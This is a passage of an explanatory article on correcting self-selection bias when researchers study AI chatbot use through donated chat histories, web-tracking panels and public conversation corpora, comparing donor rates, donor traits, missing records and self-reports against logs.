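# Correcting selection bias when studying AI use through volunteered data

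## What is volunteered data about AI use?

Volunteered data about AI use is any record of a person's dealings with an AI system that the person chose to give to researchers or make public. Most of it consists of chat histories, which contain what someone typed into ChatGPT or another chatbot and what the chatbot wrote back. Researchers want these records because chatbot companies rarely let outsiders read conversations, and because people often misremember their own habits or keep quiet about them. But people who agree to share years of private conversations probably differ from those who refuse, possibly in the behaviour under study, and researchers can't see the records of those who refuse. Statisticians call the resulting error self-selection bias.

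### One question, several answers

Suppose a health agency wants to know what share of US adults discuss their mental health with a chatbot. US adults are then the *target population*, the people an estimate should describe. (An agency that cared mainly about the safety of ChatGPT might pick weekly ChatGPT users instead, and would get a different number.)

The simplest way to collect data about AI use is to ask people. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey in which 10% of US adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, got 16% at almost the same time, but its question was broader and covered mental health information as well as advice. On a narrower question, 9% of KFF's respondents said they had talked through personal mental health concerns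 with an AI as they might with a companion, which is close to Pew's figure.

KFF used a *probability sample*, in which every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of being invited. Some of its 1,343 respondents belonged to a panel that a survey firm had built by writing to random postal addresses and dialling random phone numbers. The rest were reached through randomly generated prepaid mobile numbers. Adults who had never used a chatbot could therefore be invited, just as heavy users could. KFF then weighted the answers, counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less, until the sample matched trusted population figures, or *benchmarks*, for age, education, race, internet use and several other traits. A researcher who finds mental health conversations in volunteered chat histories could use KFF's 16% as a benchmark to check whether the volunteers are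 unusual.

Many online surveys instead use an *opt-in sample*, made up of people who put themselves forward, for example by signing up to a paid survey app. Their chances of inclusion are unknown. Such samples can give very different numbers. In George Mason University's *New survey explores the promise and peril of using AI* (2025), 53.6% of 507 adults said they used AI to help manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs. They were recruited through a marketplace of online survey suppliers, and the final sample matched the population on gender, age, ethnicity and region. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues surveyed 1,805 members of a commercial online panel aged 18 to 49, and 35% said they used AI for mental health support at least once in a typical week.

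Age doesn't explain the second gap. KFF found past-year use among 28% of adults under 30 and 18% of those aged 30 to 49, or about 22% when adjusted to the commercial panel's age mix. The panel's figure for weekly use is well above that, even though every weekly user is also a past-year user. Pew's figure for adults under 30 is also lower than the panel's, at one in five (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). Wording may explain part of the gap, since Ueda and colleagues asked about using AI to "discuss or deal with" mental health concerns, which is broader than seeking information or advice. But the respondents also look unusual. The invitation described a survey about seeking help for mental health, without mentioning AI, and 70% of those who answered had seen a mental health professional at some point. Although Ueda and colleagues set quotas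 for sex, age, race and ethnicity, they warn against treating the sample as nationally representative.

Even a perfect sample includes only what people are willing to say. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) points to evidence that people underreport their AI use because they fear disapproval.

Companies don't have to ask people how they use AI, because they hold the conversations. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. It cautioned that the estimate might change materially, because small differences in how one measures so rare an event change the result a lot. The figure covers a crisis among weekly users of one product, whereas the agency asked about ordinary talk among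 adults. Company statistics can also leave out whole groups of users: OpenAI's (2026) figures for the first quarter of 2026 cover only consumer plans, not enterprise or education accounts. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) object in *How People Use ChatGPT* that nobody outside the companies can rerun the analysis with a different definition, because the companies release summaries but not the conversations.

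Volunteered records sit between the two. A researcher who holds someone's chat history can read what that person typed, apply any definition of "discussing mental health" to it, and ask the same person about their age, job or mood. But the researcher cannot assume that the share of volunteers who discuss mental health matches the share of adults who do, because the volunteers are an opt-in sample.

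### The kinds of volunteered data

Most recent academic work that studies chatbots through volunteers uses *data donation*, in which people obtain their own records from a platform and give them to researchers. A *donor* is someone who completes this process, not someone who only says they would. People get their records in two main ways. They can request them under Article 15 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which gives individuals the right to access the personal data a company processes about them. ChatGPT users can also use a built-in function to export an archive of their whole account.

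The method is older than chatbots. Karnam and colleagues built on studies in which people gave researchers their TikTok and Twitter records, and people still commonly donate social media archives. Some projects combine sources. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), 212 people in India gave their ChatGPT logs along with Google Search and YouTube histories exported through Google Takeout. Researchers also get data from companies. The conversations in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) came from Measure Protocol, a data company that pays its members to share their ChatGPT or Gemini histories.

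*Web tracking* records a consenting person's browsing through an installed app or browser extension. It starts on the day of installation, whereas a donated archive goes back to the first conversation on the account. A tracker can record chatbot use that the person would never think to export. Depending on the tool, though, it may log only that someone opened a chatbot's page and for how long, and it can miss use inside a phone app. People may also behave differently when they know they are being recorded, which researchers call the observer effect.

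The last kind is the public corpus, a large collection of conversations that anyone can download. WildChat, which Wenting Zhao and colleagues released in 2024, came from a website that offered free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to keep and share the logs. It has since grown to 4.7 million conversations from 2.6 million users. Karnam and colleagues found that nearly 95% of those users have only one conversation in the corpus, and that only 837 have at least 100 conversations spread over 90 days or more. WildChat therefore provides very little information about people's habits.

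For *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok had published through share links. They found the links through the Internet Archive. Users decided to share a conversation only after it was over, so the observer effect shouldn't have affected what they typed. But users also chose which conversations to publish, and Yan and colleagues expect the dataset to overrepresent exchanges that went well or seemed interesting, relative to dull tasks and failures.

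ShareChat cites its low rate of toxic messages as a sign of this filter. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat, against 6.05% in WildChat. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rate was also low, at 3.08%, in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a corpus of a million conversations from a public website for trying out and comparing chatbots, where nobody had picked out conversations to share. Perhaps free access drew an unusual amount of abuse to WildChat. Either way, the rate of toxic messages in a public corpus depends heavily on how its conversations got there.

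### One donation, step by step

The procedure that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used is fairly typical.

1. They advertised a paid task on Clickworker, a platform where people do small online jobs. The advertisement explained that the study collected complete ChatGPT histories, that a program would remove names and contact details on the participant's own device, that the raw conversations would never appear in public, and that participants could withdraw. Only active ChatGPT users qualified.
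2. Anyone interested went to the study website, gave consent and confirmed that the account was their own. Participants also gave their age and gender.
3. The participant asked ChatGPT for an export and downloaded the archive, which holds every conversation along with technical metadata and account information.
4. The participant opened the archive on the study's upload page. Before anything left the machine, a script in the browser stripped out personal names, email addresses and other direct identifiers, including the account profile. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), which analyses the same donations, generic placeholders stand where names and locations used to be.
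5. The participant uploaded the cleaned file and received a fixed payment, at or above the local minimum hourly wage for the time the task should take.

The script can't catch everything, because people describe their workplaces, illnesses and relatives, and a combination of such details can identify someone without a name. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella therefore treat the cleaned files as sensitive. They publish labels for each conversation (topic, purpose, language, month) and let academics apply for access to part of the text.

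The consent form in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) told donors that the researchers would keep no link between a person and their history, so nobody could delete a donation later on request. This protects donors if the files leak, but it also means the researchers can't attach new survey answers to old histories, which makes it harder to check later how unusual the donors were.

### Two donation studies

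Karnam and colleagues recruited 300 ChatGPT users through Prolific, another platform for paid online studies, between July 2025 and January 2026, and collected about 138,000 of their conversations. Donors needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Half lived in the United States and the rest in Germany, Italy, Spain and France, and 61% were men. The researchers paid donors $5 for the required conversations, $2 for a survey, and a few dollars more for optional files such as uploaded documents. They did not collect the file containing donors' profile details.

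Health was the most common topic, at 10.1% of conversations, and mental health made up 5.7%. The share of donors who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a given month rose from around 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025. A language model labelled the conversations, and its topic labels were right 70% of the time on a sample that people had checked by hand, so the small percentages are rough. The health agency also can't use the 5.7% as its estimate, because it wants a share of adults and this is a share of conversations among 300 regular users. Karnam and colleagues say they were looking for trends and emerging risks, not exact population estimates.

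Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected conversations in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, where there was almost no evidence of this kind. Their 1,252 donors gave 202,590 conversations, dating from December 2022 to February 2026. Personal use accounted for 55% to 64% of conversations in each country, and coursework and work accounted for roughly a fifth each.

Their other main result concerns conversations in which users share feelings or reflections. Among 449 longer-term users, the share of such conversations rose by 13.7 percentage points between their first three active months and their last three, and it rose for 81% of these users. But the classifier overcounts. A human reader judged that only about a third of the conversations it put in this category belonged there. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella therefore treat the overall shares as upper bounds, and the size of the rise deserves some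 of the same caution.

By the paper's own account, its sample consists of active, digitally literate ChatGPT users who do paid online work and were willing to sell their history, so it can't give national rates for any of the four countries. In India, 77% of donors were men. Few donors hold salaried office jobs, so the share of work conversations is probably too low. The many conversations about earning money online are probably due in part to recruiting through Clickworker, a site where people do that. Differences between countries might only reflect who uses Clickworker in each.

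The rise within individual users is more reliable because it comes from comparing each donor with their own earlier behavior, so donors don't need to resemble anyone else. Concluding that ChatGPT users in general have changed in the same way would still require an extra assumption.

### Who is missing, and whether it matters

People can be missing from a study because of incomplete coverage or nonresponse. *Coverage* is the extent to which a recruitment method can reach the target population. Someone in Lagos who only uses Gemini, or the assistant inside WhatsApp, could not have been included in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, however willing they were. *Nonresponse* occurs when people a study reaches don't take part. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) draws on an earlier study in which 767 of 2,884 participants finished and donated their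 ChatGPT history.

An estimate from donated data will still be right if the people who didn't donate use chatbots exactly as the donors do. If they differ only in ways the researcher has measured, the researcher can probably correct the estimate. This second case is called *ignorable selection*, which means that among people with the same measured background variables, taking part is unrelated to the outcome. Suppose young women donate more often than older men, but within each age and gender group, such as women aged 18 to 29, people who discuss depression with ChatGPT are exactly as likely to donate as those who don't. A researcher who knows each donor's age and gender can then correct the overall estimate by giving older men more weight.

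Under *non-ignorable selection*, taking part still depends on the outcome after the measured background variables are held fixed. If, among those same young women, the ones who have told ChatGPT about their depression refuse more often because of what is in the file, weighting by age and gender won't correct the bias. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had turned to chatbots for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, and that most of them had told no one. People who keep something from their friends might well keep it from a research team. The bias might also run the other way if people who talk to a chatbot every night are more interested in a study about chatbots or more comfortable sharing their data.

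The donated files can't show which it is, because that would require comparing them with the files of people who refused. The usual clue is that a sample matches the population on every measured trait but still differs from an outside benchmark. The George Mason sample looks like such a case. It has the right mix of ages, genders, ethnicities and regions, but its rate of mental health use is more than three times KFF's. Some of that gap must come from the different questions, and it's hard to say how much without a survey that asks both kinds of sample the same question.

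## Who donates their data, and who drops out?

GESIS, a German social science institute, recruited 1,768 people for a panel study called GESIS Panel.dbd through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and another 800 from ALLBUS, a national survey based on a probability sample. In 2023 the panel asked both groups whether they had ever used ChatGPT. Regular use was twice as common among the people recruited through advertisements as among those from ALLBUS, according to GESIS's *Digital Technologies and Sampling* (2025).

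GESIS also compared the two groups on all five possible answers, from "regularly" to not knowing what ChatGPT was. For each answer, it divided the gap between the groups' percentages by the ALLBUS percentage. These relative differences averaged 37%. This measure can make small gaps look large. If 5% of ALLBUS respondents and 10% of the other group used ChatGPT regularly, the relative difference would be 100%, for a gap of five points. Still, the same calculation for four opinions about AI, such as whether it makes life better, gave only 15%. Recruiting through advertisements seems to have distorted the results on ChatGPT use more than those on opinions about AI.

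The data are from 2023, when about 18% of the whole panel didn't know what ChatGPT was, so the gap today could be quite different. The ALLBUS group is also an imperfect benchmark, because its 800 members had agreed to join a panel about digital life. If keen chatbot users were more likely to agree, the gap between the advertisement group and German adults in general was bigger than GESIS measured.

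### From the request to the file

People who join a study can still leave before they donate anything. Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?*, counted how many did so among members of a German opt-in panel who used Facebook at least several times a month. At the end of a survey in December 2021, the researchers offered 1,092 people a five-minute task for an extra €2 in panel points, without saying what it was. The 913 who carried on learned that they would be donating two Facebook files covering the past three months. One listed when they had accessed their account, and the other listed topics that Facebook had inferred would interest them.

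Of these 913 people, 725 (79%) said they were willing. Only 345 donated at least one file that the researchers could match to a survey, which is 48% of the willing, 38% of those who heard the request and 32% of those who got the original offer. Donors had to download two archives, save them, add a personal code to each file name and upload them on a different website. Some left out the code. The researchers matched many of these files by their time stamps but could not match 38, so some people who completed every other step may be missing from the analysis.

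Keusch, Struminskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Data Donation as a Method to Measure Physical Activity in Older Adults*, repeated the exercise in the LISS panel, a Dutch online panel that recruits members at random from the population register. Early in 2024 they surveyed 2,086 members aged 50 or over, then asked those with a suitable phone to donate the daily step counts or travel distances stored on it. Of the 1,883 people who saw this request, 606 agreed, 354 started the donation and 256 finished it. Donors made up 12% of survey respondents.

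Each study lost the most people at a different stage. Most of the Facebook users agreed to donate, but about half of those who agreed never did, whereas two thirds of the older Dutch adults declined at the start. The difference probably has a lot to do with who was in each panel. The Facebook users came from a German panel whose members had all installed software that tracked their online activity, so they were already used to handing over data. For this reason, Keusch and colleagues expect willingness in the general population to be lower than the 79% they found.

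Two more requests in the LISS panel had similar results. Mulder (2026), in *From Surveys to Digital Traces*, reports that 929 of 3,598 survey participants agreed to donate data about their WhatsApp group chats and 492 donated. Kompier, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *From willingness to usable energy data*, asked for records of household energy use, which people could send as a file, a screenshot or a photo. They also checked whether the donations were usable, which most studies don't do. A donation had to cover at least seven days with at least one reading a day. About 700 people agreed to donate, and the researchers received 270 usable donations.

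| | Facebook files (Germany) | Phone activity (Netherlands, 50+) | WhatsApp groups (Netherlands) | Energy use (Netherlands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the survey | 1,092 | 2,086 | 3,598 | 2,600 |
| Agreed to donate | 725 | 606 | 929 | about 700 |
| Donated | 345 | 256 | 492 | 270 (usable) |
| Donors as a share of those who agreed | 48% | 42% | 53% | 39% |
| Donors as a share of those surveyed | 32% | 12% | 14% | 10% |

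In all four studies, roughly half of the people who agreed to donate never did, but the share differs in other studies. Keusch and colleagues cite one Dutch study in which only 15% of those who agreed to share their phone's screen-time record did so, and another in which 69% of the teenagers who agreed sent in their Instagram data. According to *Can't get enough data?*, studies that ask for data after a survey typically get it from no more than 25% of people. The ChatGPT donation study mentioned earlier had a similar rate, 27%.

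Even the 10% to 14% rate in the Dutch studies is presumably higher than it would be among people approached from scratch, because LISS members had already agreed to answer surveys every month.

People's stated willingness to donate data only weakly predicts whether they will donate. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* (Kmetty and Stefkovics, 2025) compares the two. In a 2022 survey, people said how willing they would be to donate social media data in various imaginary situations, and nine months later the researchers invited the same people to a real donation study. The correlation between stated willingness and actual donation was 0.28, so stated willingness accounted for only about 8% of the variation in donating. Attitudes were better at predicting who said yes, while demographic traits were better at predicting who donated. A study of stated willingness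 can therefore give wrong results about who donates as well as how many people do.

### Why people refuse and why they fail

The reasons people give for not donating depend on when they drop out. In the Facebook study, 24% of those who refused and explained why said they wanted to protect their privacy, 20% feared that someone would misuse the data, and 14% expected technical problems. Among people who agreed but then didn't donate, only 41 gave a reason, and 83% of them described a technical problem with downloading, unpacking or uploading the files.

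Among older Dutch adults who refused to donate their data, 27% of the answers were about expected difficulties with the process, 21% were about privacy, and 20% were about doubts that the data or the research would be useful.

Some people refuse because they think they have nothing worth donating. Valerie Hase and colleagues analysed 898 written explanations from two donation studies, one in Germany and one in the Netherlands (Data Donation Symposium, *Extended Program*, 2024). Privacy was the most common concern in both countries, at 40% in Germany and 53% in the Netherlands. But 26% of the Germans, compared with 4% of the Dutch, said their data were irrelevant because they rarely used the platforms in question.

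Someone who asked ChatGPT three questions last year may well decide that their history isn't worth the trouble of exporting. If enough light users think this way, donors will use chatbots more than the average user does, and estimates of typical use will be too high.

Donors and non-donors in the Facebook study didn't differ in how often they said they used Facebook. But the study only included people who used Facebook at least several times a month, so it left out the lightest users. It also relied on self-reports, which are often wrong. In their later paper, Keusch and colleagues cite a study in which heavier social media users were more likely to donate.

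### How donors differ

Younger people are usually more likely to donate. Among iPhone owners in the Dutch activity study, around 36% of those aged 50 to 54 donated their step counts, compared with 17% of those aged 70 to 74 and 3% of those aged 80 or over. Age was also the only trait that predicted who would finish after starting. *Opting in but not Donating?*, which covers an attempt to add people's Google searches to a survey about the 2025 German federal election, also reports that younger people were more likely to agree and to finish.

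The Facebook study, however, found no effect of age, and donors were older than average in a Dutch comparison by the communication researcher Ernesto de León. I can't reconcile all of these results, though a peak in donation in middle age might explain some of the conflict.

Gender mainly predicts whether people agree to donate their data. Women were about seven points less willing than men to donate their Facebook data, and Dutch women over 50 were about seven points less willing to donate their activity data. Among people who agreed, gender did not predict who would finish in either study. The Google Search study also found gender differences only in willingness.

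The findings on education differ by country. Among the older Dutch adults, the share with a high level of education was 17 percentage points higher among donors than in the whole survey. Kompier and colleagues also found that people with more education were more willing to donate their energy records. The two German studies, on Facebook and Google Search, found no differences by education. Perhaps members of an online panel like the one in the Facebook study are all fairly comfortable with online tasks, whatever their schooling, while a panel drawn from a population register includes more people who aren't.

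Several of these traits may have comfort with technology in common. Strycharz, Meppelink and colleagues (2024), in *The blind spot in data donations*, studied 289 participants from a Dutch sampling frame of 1,178. Donating was related to age and to digital and algorithmic efficacy (roughly, people's confidence that they can handle digital tools and the algorithms behind them), but not to privacy concerns or trust. Strycharz and colleagues suggest that people stay out because they lack the skills rather than because they are worried.

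Keusch and colleagues also found that skills were linked to donation. For each additional activity that older Dutch adults did on their smartphones, they were three percentage points more likely to agree to donate and two points more likely to start. The type of phone also mattered. About 23% of iPhone owners donated, compared with about 7% of owners of the phone type with the lowest rate. Apple's instructions had 9 steps, Google's had 11 and Samsung's had 17. The study can't show how much of the difference the extra steps caused, because people choose their own phones.

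On trust, however, the German and Dutch studies by Keusch and colleagues contradict Strycharz and colleagues. In the Facebook study, each extra point on an 11-point scale of trust in researchers was associated with a probability of agreeing that was one percentage point higher and a probability of finishing that was two points higher. Among the older Dutch adults, the third with the most trust in government and research organisations made up a share of donors 17 percentage points larger than their share of the whole survey. An effect of one or two percentage points per step is easy to miss with 289 participants, so the "blind spot" study is weak evidence that trust doesn't matter.

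People who trusted Facebook less were no more willing to donate, but they were more likely to finish the donation. Keusch and colleagues suggest that sceptical users wanted to see what Facebook knew about them. In the Dutch activity study, people with less trust in technology companies were also more likely to start the donation. If this carries over to chatbots, donors might include unusually many people who trust universities and distrust AI companies.

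The evidence on politics is just as mixed. In the Google Search study, Green voters were more willing than others to donate and more likely to finish. Voters of the FDP, a pro-business liberal party, were also more likely to finish. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for age, gender and education. In 2024, de León and colleagues reported in the symposium programme a broad consensus that people on the political right were harder to recruit. But the donors in de León's own comparison were less left-leaning than the sample they came from.

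Some of these conflicts probably come from differences between platforms. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) summarises a study of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in which donation rates and the traits that predicted donation varied by platform. None of the studies of donor traits cited here involved chatbot conversations, which can be far more private than step counts, so the traits of chatbot donors may differ again.

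### When donors differ in the outcome itself

Most of these traits matter to a researcher mainly if they are related to what the study measures. The Dutch activity study is unusual because its survey had already asked everyone about their health and exercise, so Keusch and colleagues could compare the donors with all survey respondents on the subject of the donated data.

The donors were healthier. The share reporting excellent or very good health was 6 percentage points higher among donors, and the share with the most difficulty doing everyday tasks was 14 points lower. Donors were also less likely to be in the groups that walked, cycled or did strenuous exercise on the fewest days. However, they sat more, perhaps because far more of them had paid jobs. Keusch and colleagues call the overall pattern a "healthy donor bias".

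Much of the link between health and donation seems to come from other traits. When the researchers held age, education, income, trust and smartphone use fixed, health and exercise had little to do with who donated. People with a chronic illness were six points more likely to agree to donate, and no other health or exercise measure predicted agreeing. Among those who agreed, overweight people were nine points less likely to start, and people whose health limited their activities were also somewhat less likely to. No health measure predicted finishing, although with only 354 people left, the researchers could have missed a moderate effect.

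This suggests that selection was partly ignorable. A researcher could probably correct much of the health gap using the donors' ages, incomes and smartphone habits, but less of it using only age and gender. Some of the gap might remain either way, because a few health measures still predicted taking part.

### Asking the same people again

Researchers often want data from the same people more than once, for example to see whether a new chatbot feature changes their habits. People who have donated before are much easier to recruit. Mulder reports that 40% to 60% of earlier donors in the LISS panel donated again in a later study, while only about 6% to 10% of panel members became new donors. A panel that runs many donation studies could therefore come to rely on the same small group.

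Opt-in panels lose more people between rounds. *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms* covers two rounds of a German study, in August 2024 and February 2025. The panel had quotas for age, gender and education, and oversampled young adults. In the first round, 297 of 2,318 eligible participants (12.8%) donated data from at least one platform. Rates for individual platforms ranged from 5.8% of TikTok users to 8.2% of Instagram users.

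In the second round, 162 of 1,159 participants (14.0%) donated, a higher rate than in the first. The rise is small enough to be chance. It may also reflect who returned, since half of the original participants hadn't come back and those who did were probably more cooperative. The researchers see the rise as a hopeful sign that people get used to donating. However, the second-round donors were only 7% of everyone in the first round, and 68% of the 297 people who donated the first time did not donate again.

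The half who left were disproportionately young, so the share of participants aged 18 to 27 fell from 34% to 24%. This matters for any study of chatbots because young adults use them most. Some data were also lost because Facebook changed the structure of its export files during the second round, and the researchers' software could no longer read an unknown number of them.

Researchers have tried various ways to win people back, with modest results. In *Can tailored recruitment messaging increase digital trace data donation compliance?*, De León, Votta and colleagues (2025) responded to people's particular reasons for refusing, which changed the minds of 5% of them.

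### Do the differences change the findings?

A sample that doesn't represent the population can still show accurately how two things are related. Suppose donors are younger than other adults, and lonely people use chatbots more than others do, by the same amount at every age. The donors' average chatbot use will be a wrong estimate for all adults, but the estimated link between loneliness and chatbot use will be about right. That estimate will be wrong if the link differs between groups that donate at different rates.

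De León tested how often this happens, and Bruns (2026) summarised the results from a June 2026 conference talk in *How Representative Are Data Donations?*. Of about 4,600 members of a Dutch probability sample invited to donate, 500 did. Because the panel held information on everyone, de León could compare the donors with the full sample.

The donors were more agreeable and more open to new experiences than the full sample, but less conscientious and less extraverted. The lower conscientiousness is a little surprising, given how tedious donating is. Donors also had more digital skills, education and trust in science, and were older and less left-leaning.

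De León then tested whether the relationships between people's traits and their use of online news, social media and search engines differed in size between the donors and the full sample. The relationships were often similar, though some changed direction. De León concluded that the donors differ, but not enough to drastically alter what researchers can infer, and that data donation is more defensible than critics had assumed.

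This is encouraging but limited. With 500 donors, the estimate of any one relationship is imprecise, so a test can easily miss a real difference. The comparison can also use only what the panel knew about everyone, because nobody has the records of people who refused. It therefore can't show whether relationships that appear only in the records, such as those involving what people talk about with a chatbot at night, would hold up too. It also doesn't help with questions about how common something is, like the health agency's.

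Even if only some relationships change direction among donors, those reversals can seriously mislead researchers. Suppose that each step up a loneliness scale goes with two more chatbot sessions a week among people with good digital skills, but three fewer among people with poor skills. If half of all adults have good skills, each step goes with half a session fewer on average. If 80% of donors have good skills, each step goes with one session more on average among donors. A researcher with only the donors' data would report that lonelier people use chatbots more, and could find the mistake only by having measured digital skills and checking the two groups separately.

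## What is missing from the records people donate?

Selection also happens within a single donor's record. Some people delete embarrassing chats before exporting their history, and many use AI in places that a ChatGPT archive or a browser tracker doesn't cover. If the missing conversations differ from the ones that remain, the record is a biased sample of the donor's AI use, even when the donors as a group match the population.

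### What an export contains

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) describes the files that regular ChatGPT users received when they requested their data under the GDPR. The main file contains the text of their conversations, the time of each message, the model that answered and other technical details. Other files list the conversations they shared with others and the answers they rated.

Researchers often keep only part of this. For *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Voncken (2025) asked donors for only the conversations file and kept seven fields: the question, the answer, the time of each, the position of the exchange in its conversation, and codes for the donor and the conversation.

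The conversations file doesn't show what used to be in the account. Deleted chats disappear from the user's history, and ChatGPT's temporary chats, meant for conversations the user doesn't want in their history, never enter it, so neither should appear in an export. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, asked 52 people for their entire ChatGPT or Claude histories but acknowledge that donors could have left some conversations out.

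A donor who deletes three of thirty chats about depression still counts as someone who discusses depression with a chatbot, but a donor who had only three and deletes them all does not. An estimate of how many people discuss depression will therefore mainly miss people who raised it once or twice, and there may be many of them.

Researchers also leave data out. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* excludes donors who had sent ten or fewer messages, roughly the bottom tenth. That makes sense for a study of what long histories reveal about people's health, but it removes the lightest users, who may already be less likely to donate. For *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, researchers protected their student donors by collecting no demographic information, so nobody can weight those students by age or gender.

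### Conversations outside the archive

People can use ChatGPT without logging in, and nobody can export those conversations because they don't belong to an account. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) gives a rough idea of how common they are. It uses records from Comscore, which measures web audiences by tracking US households' browsing on their computers. The records don't include what anyone typed, but they include the web address that the browser contacts each time someone sends ChatGPT a message, and this address differs for logged-in and anonymous users.

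In July 2025, the only month with good coverage of these addresses, the panel sent 184,030 messages while logged in and 31,320 while logged out. About 15% of the messages would be missing from exports even if every household in the panel donated. This figure covers only computers and could be quite different on phones, where people probably stay logged in to an app.

Other gaps arise when people divide their use between services. Someone who asks ChatGPT for help with code and a companion app for comfort will appear, from a ChatGPT archive, to use AI only for code. Someone with both a personal account and an employer's account may donate records only from the personal one. Cheng and colleagues accepted histories from either ChatGPT or Claude, which let more people take part, but a donor who used both might still have uploaded only one.

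AI inside other products is harder still to collect. Conversations with the assistant in WhatsApp don't appear in a ChatGPT archive, and neither do the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. Shi and colleagues found that in 79% of ChatGPT sessions, the household also visited Google, Bing or Yahoo, or followed a link from one of them, within half an hour. If someone asks ChatGPT about a symptom and then reads Google's AI summary about it, their donated ChatGPT archive includes only the ChatGPT conversation.

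### What a desktop tracker covers

An exported archive is tied to an account, so it includes conversations from the owner's phone as well as their computer. A web tracker also records visits made without an account, but only on devices that have the tracking software.

Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, used Comscore data on the home computers of more than 200,000 US households from 2021 to 2024. The panel didn't match the country very well. Households with incomes below $60,000 made up 57% of it, compared with 39% of internet-using households in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Household heads aged 45 to 54 made up 39% of the panel and 18% of the survey. Blank and colleagues therefore weighted the households so that the panel's combined distribution of income and age matched the survey's.

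After weighting, 9.3% of households had used ChatGPT by the last quarter of 2023. Two Pew surveys that Blank and colleagues cite found that 18% of adults had used it by July 2023 and 23% by February 2024. The panel's figure is about half as high, though it should normally be higher, because a household counts as a user once anyone has opened ChatGPT on its computer.

The panel's figures are lower than Pew's, probably mostly because they leave out some ChatGPT use. The panel doesn't cover phones, and Blank and colleagues also removed computers labelled as work-owned, whereas Pew's figures include people who use ChatGPT only at work. Blank and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound.

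Weighting by age and income can't correct for missing phone use. Suppose that 40% of people in one age and income group use ChatGPT, and half of those users do so only on their phones. A panel that records only computer use will show 20% for that group. Weighting changes how much the group counts in the national average, but the group's own figure is still 20%. Weighting could help only if the researcher also knew who uses AI mainly on a phone and the data included some of those people's phone use.

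Missing records also affect estimates of change. Shi and colleagues followed households that started using ChatGPT steadily, and weighted them by age and income in a similar way. Compared with households that hadn't yet started, they made fewer searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo after the first few weeks. By weeks 20 to 30 the drop was about 14 searches a week, or 39% of their earlier average. ChatGPT may have replaced some of their searches, but the panel would show the same drop if these households were moving their searches to their phones faster than the others were. Shi and colleagues note that their data exclude mobile activity, and they don't claim that ChatGPT caused the decline.

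Shared computers cause a different error. Comscore assigns each identifier to a machine, and both studies treat one machine as one household. In Blank and colleagues' data, the recorded age is that of the head of the household. If a 15-year-old uses the family computer to ask ChatGPT about an essay or a breakup, the conversation counts towards a parent's age group. This probably happens fairly often, since Instructure, a learning platform used by many schools and universities, was among the five sites for productive tasks on which these households spent the most time in 2021.

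### What people say and what their logs show

Asking people directly is an alternative to using logs, which miss a lot, but self-reports also contain errors, and the size of those errors depends on the question.

Cheng and colleagues studied how often people treat AI as an oracle, meaning they ask it to settle a personal question for them. They defined eight roles for AI, in four pairs. In the pair about decisions, for example, the AI either chooses for the user ("Make a plan for what I should do this evening") or lays out options and leaves the choice to them. The 52 donors first picked the roles in which they had used AI and ranked them by frequency. A language model then sorted 140,834 messages from their histories into the eight roles or none.

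Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named their most frequent role. Random guessing would have got six or seven right. Donors tended to underreport oracle roles. When an oracle role was among a donor's three most common roles in the logs, the donor left it out or ranked it in the bottom three 49% of the time, compared with 19% for other roles. Across the whole group, having the AI make a decision was the most common role in the logs but came third in the self-reports.

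The same people supplied the answers and the logs, so differences between donors and non-donors can't explain this gap. It could come from faulty memory, reluctance to admit such use, missing conversations or labelling errors. The model's labels matched those of two human experts on 72% and 74% of a test sample, and donors may have understood the roles differently from the model. Random labelling errors would probably have affected both kinds of role about equally, though, so they don't easily explain why oracle use was so much more underreported. Older conversations don't explain it either, since the pattern held when Cheng and colleagues looked only at the past six months, the period they had asked about.

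When donors saw an analysis of their histories, 92% agreed that it was accurate. This is weak support, since people easily agree with detailed reports about themselves. But two thirds of them expressed surprise, which suggests that many hadn't simply been hiding what they knew.

The donors were also an unusual group. Of 932 people who started the screening survey, 139 qualified because they regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters and had more than 50 past conversations. Of those, 52 completed the study. People who use chatbots less may find it easier to remember what they did.

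Voncken's results suggest that people are better at reporting how much they use ChatGPT than how they use it. He recruited people through a company intranet and his own Instagram account. Of the 93 who started the survey, 24 uploaded their ChatGPT history. To protect donors' privacy, Voncken kept no link between the survey answers and the uploaded histories, so he could only compare the 24 histories as a group with the answers of 24 survey respondents, who weren't necessarily the same people.

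| | Survey answers compared with logs |
|---|---|
| Sessions per week | about 2.5 more in the survey |
| Sessions on a typical day | about the same |
| Minutes per session | about the same |
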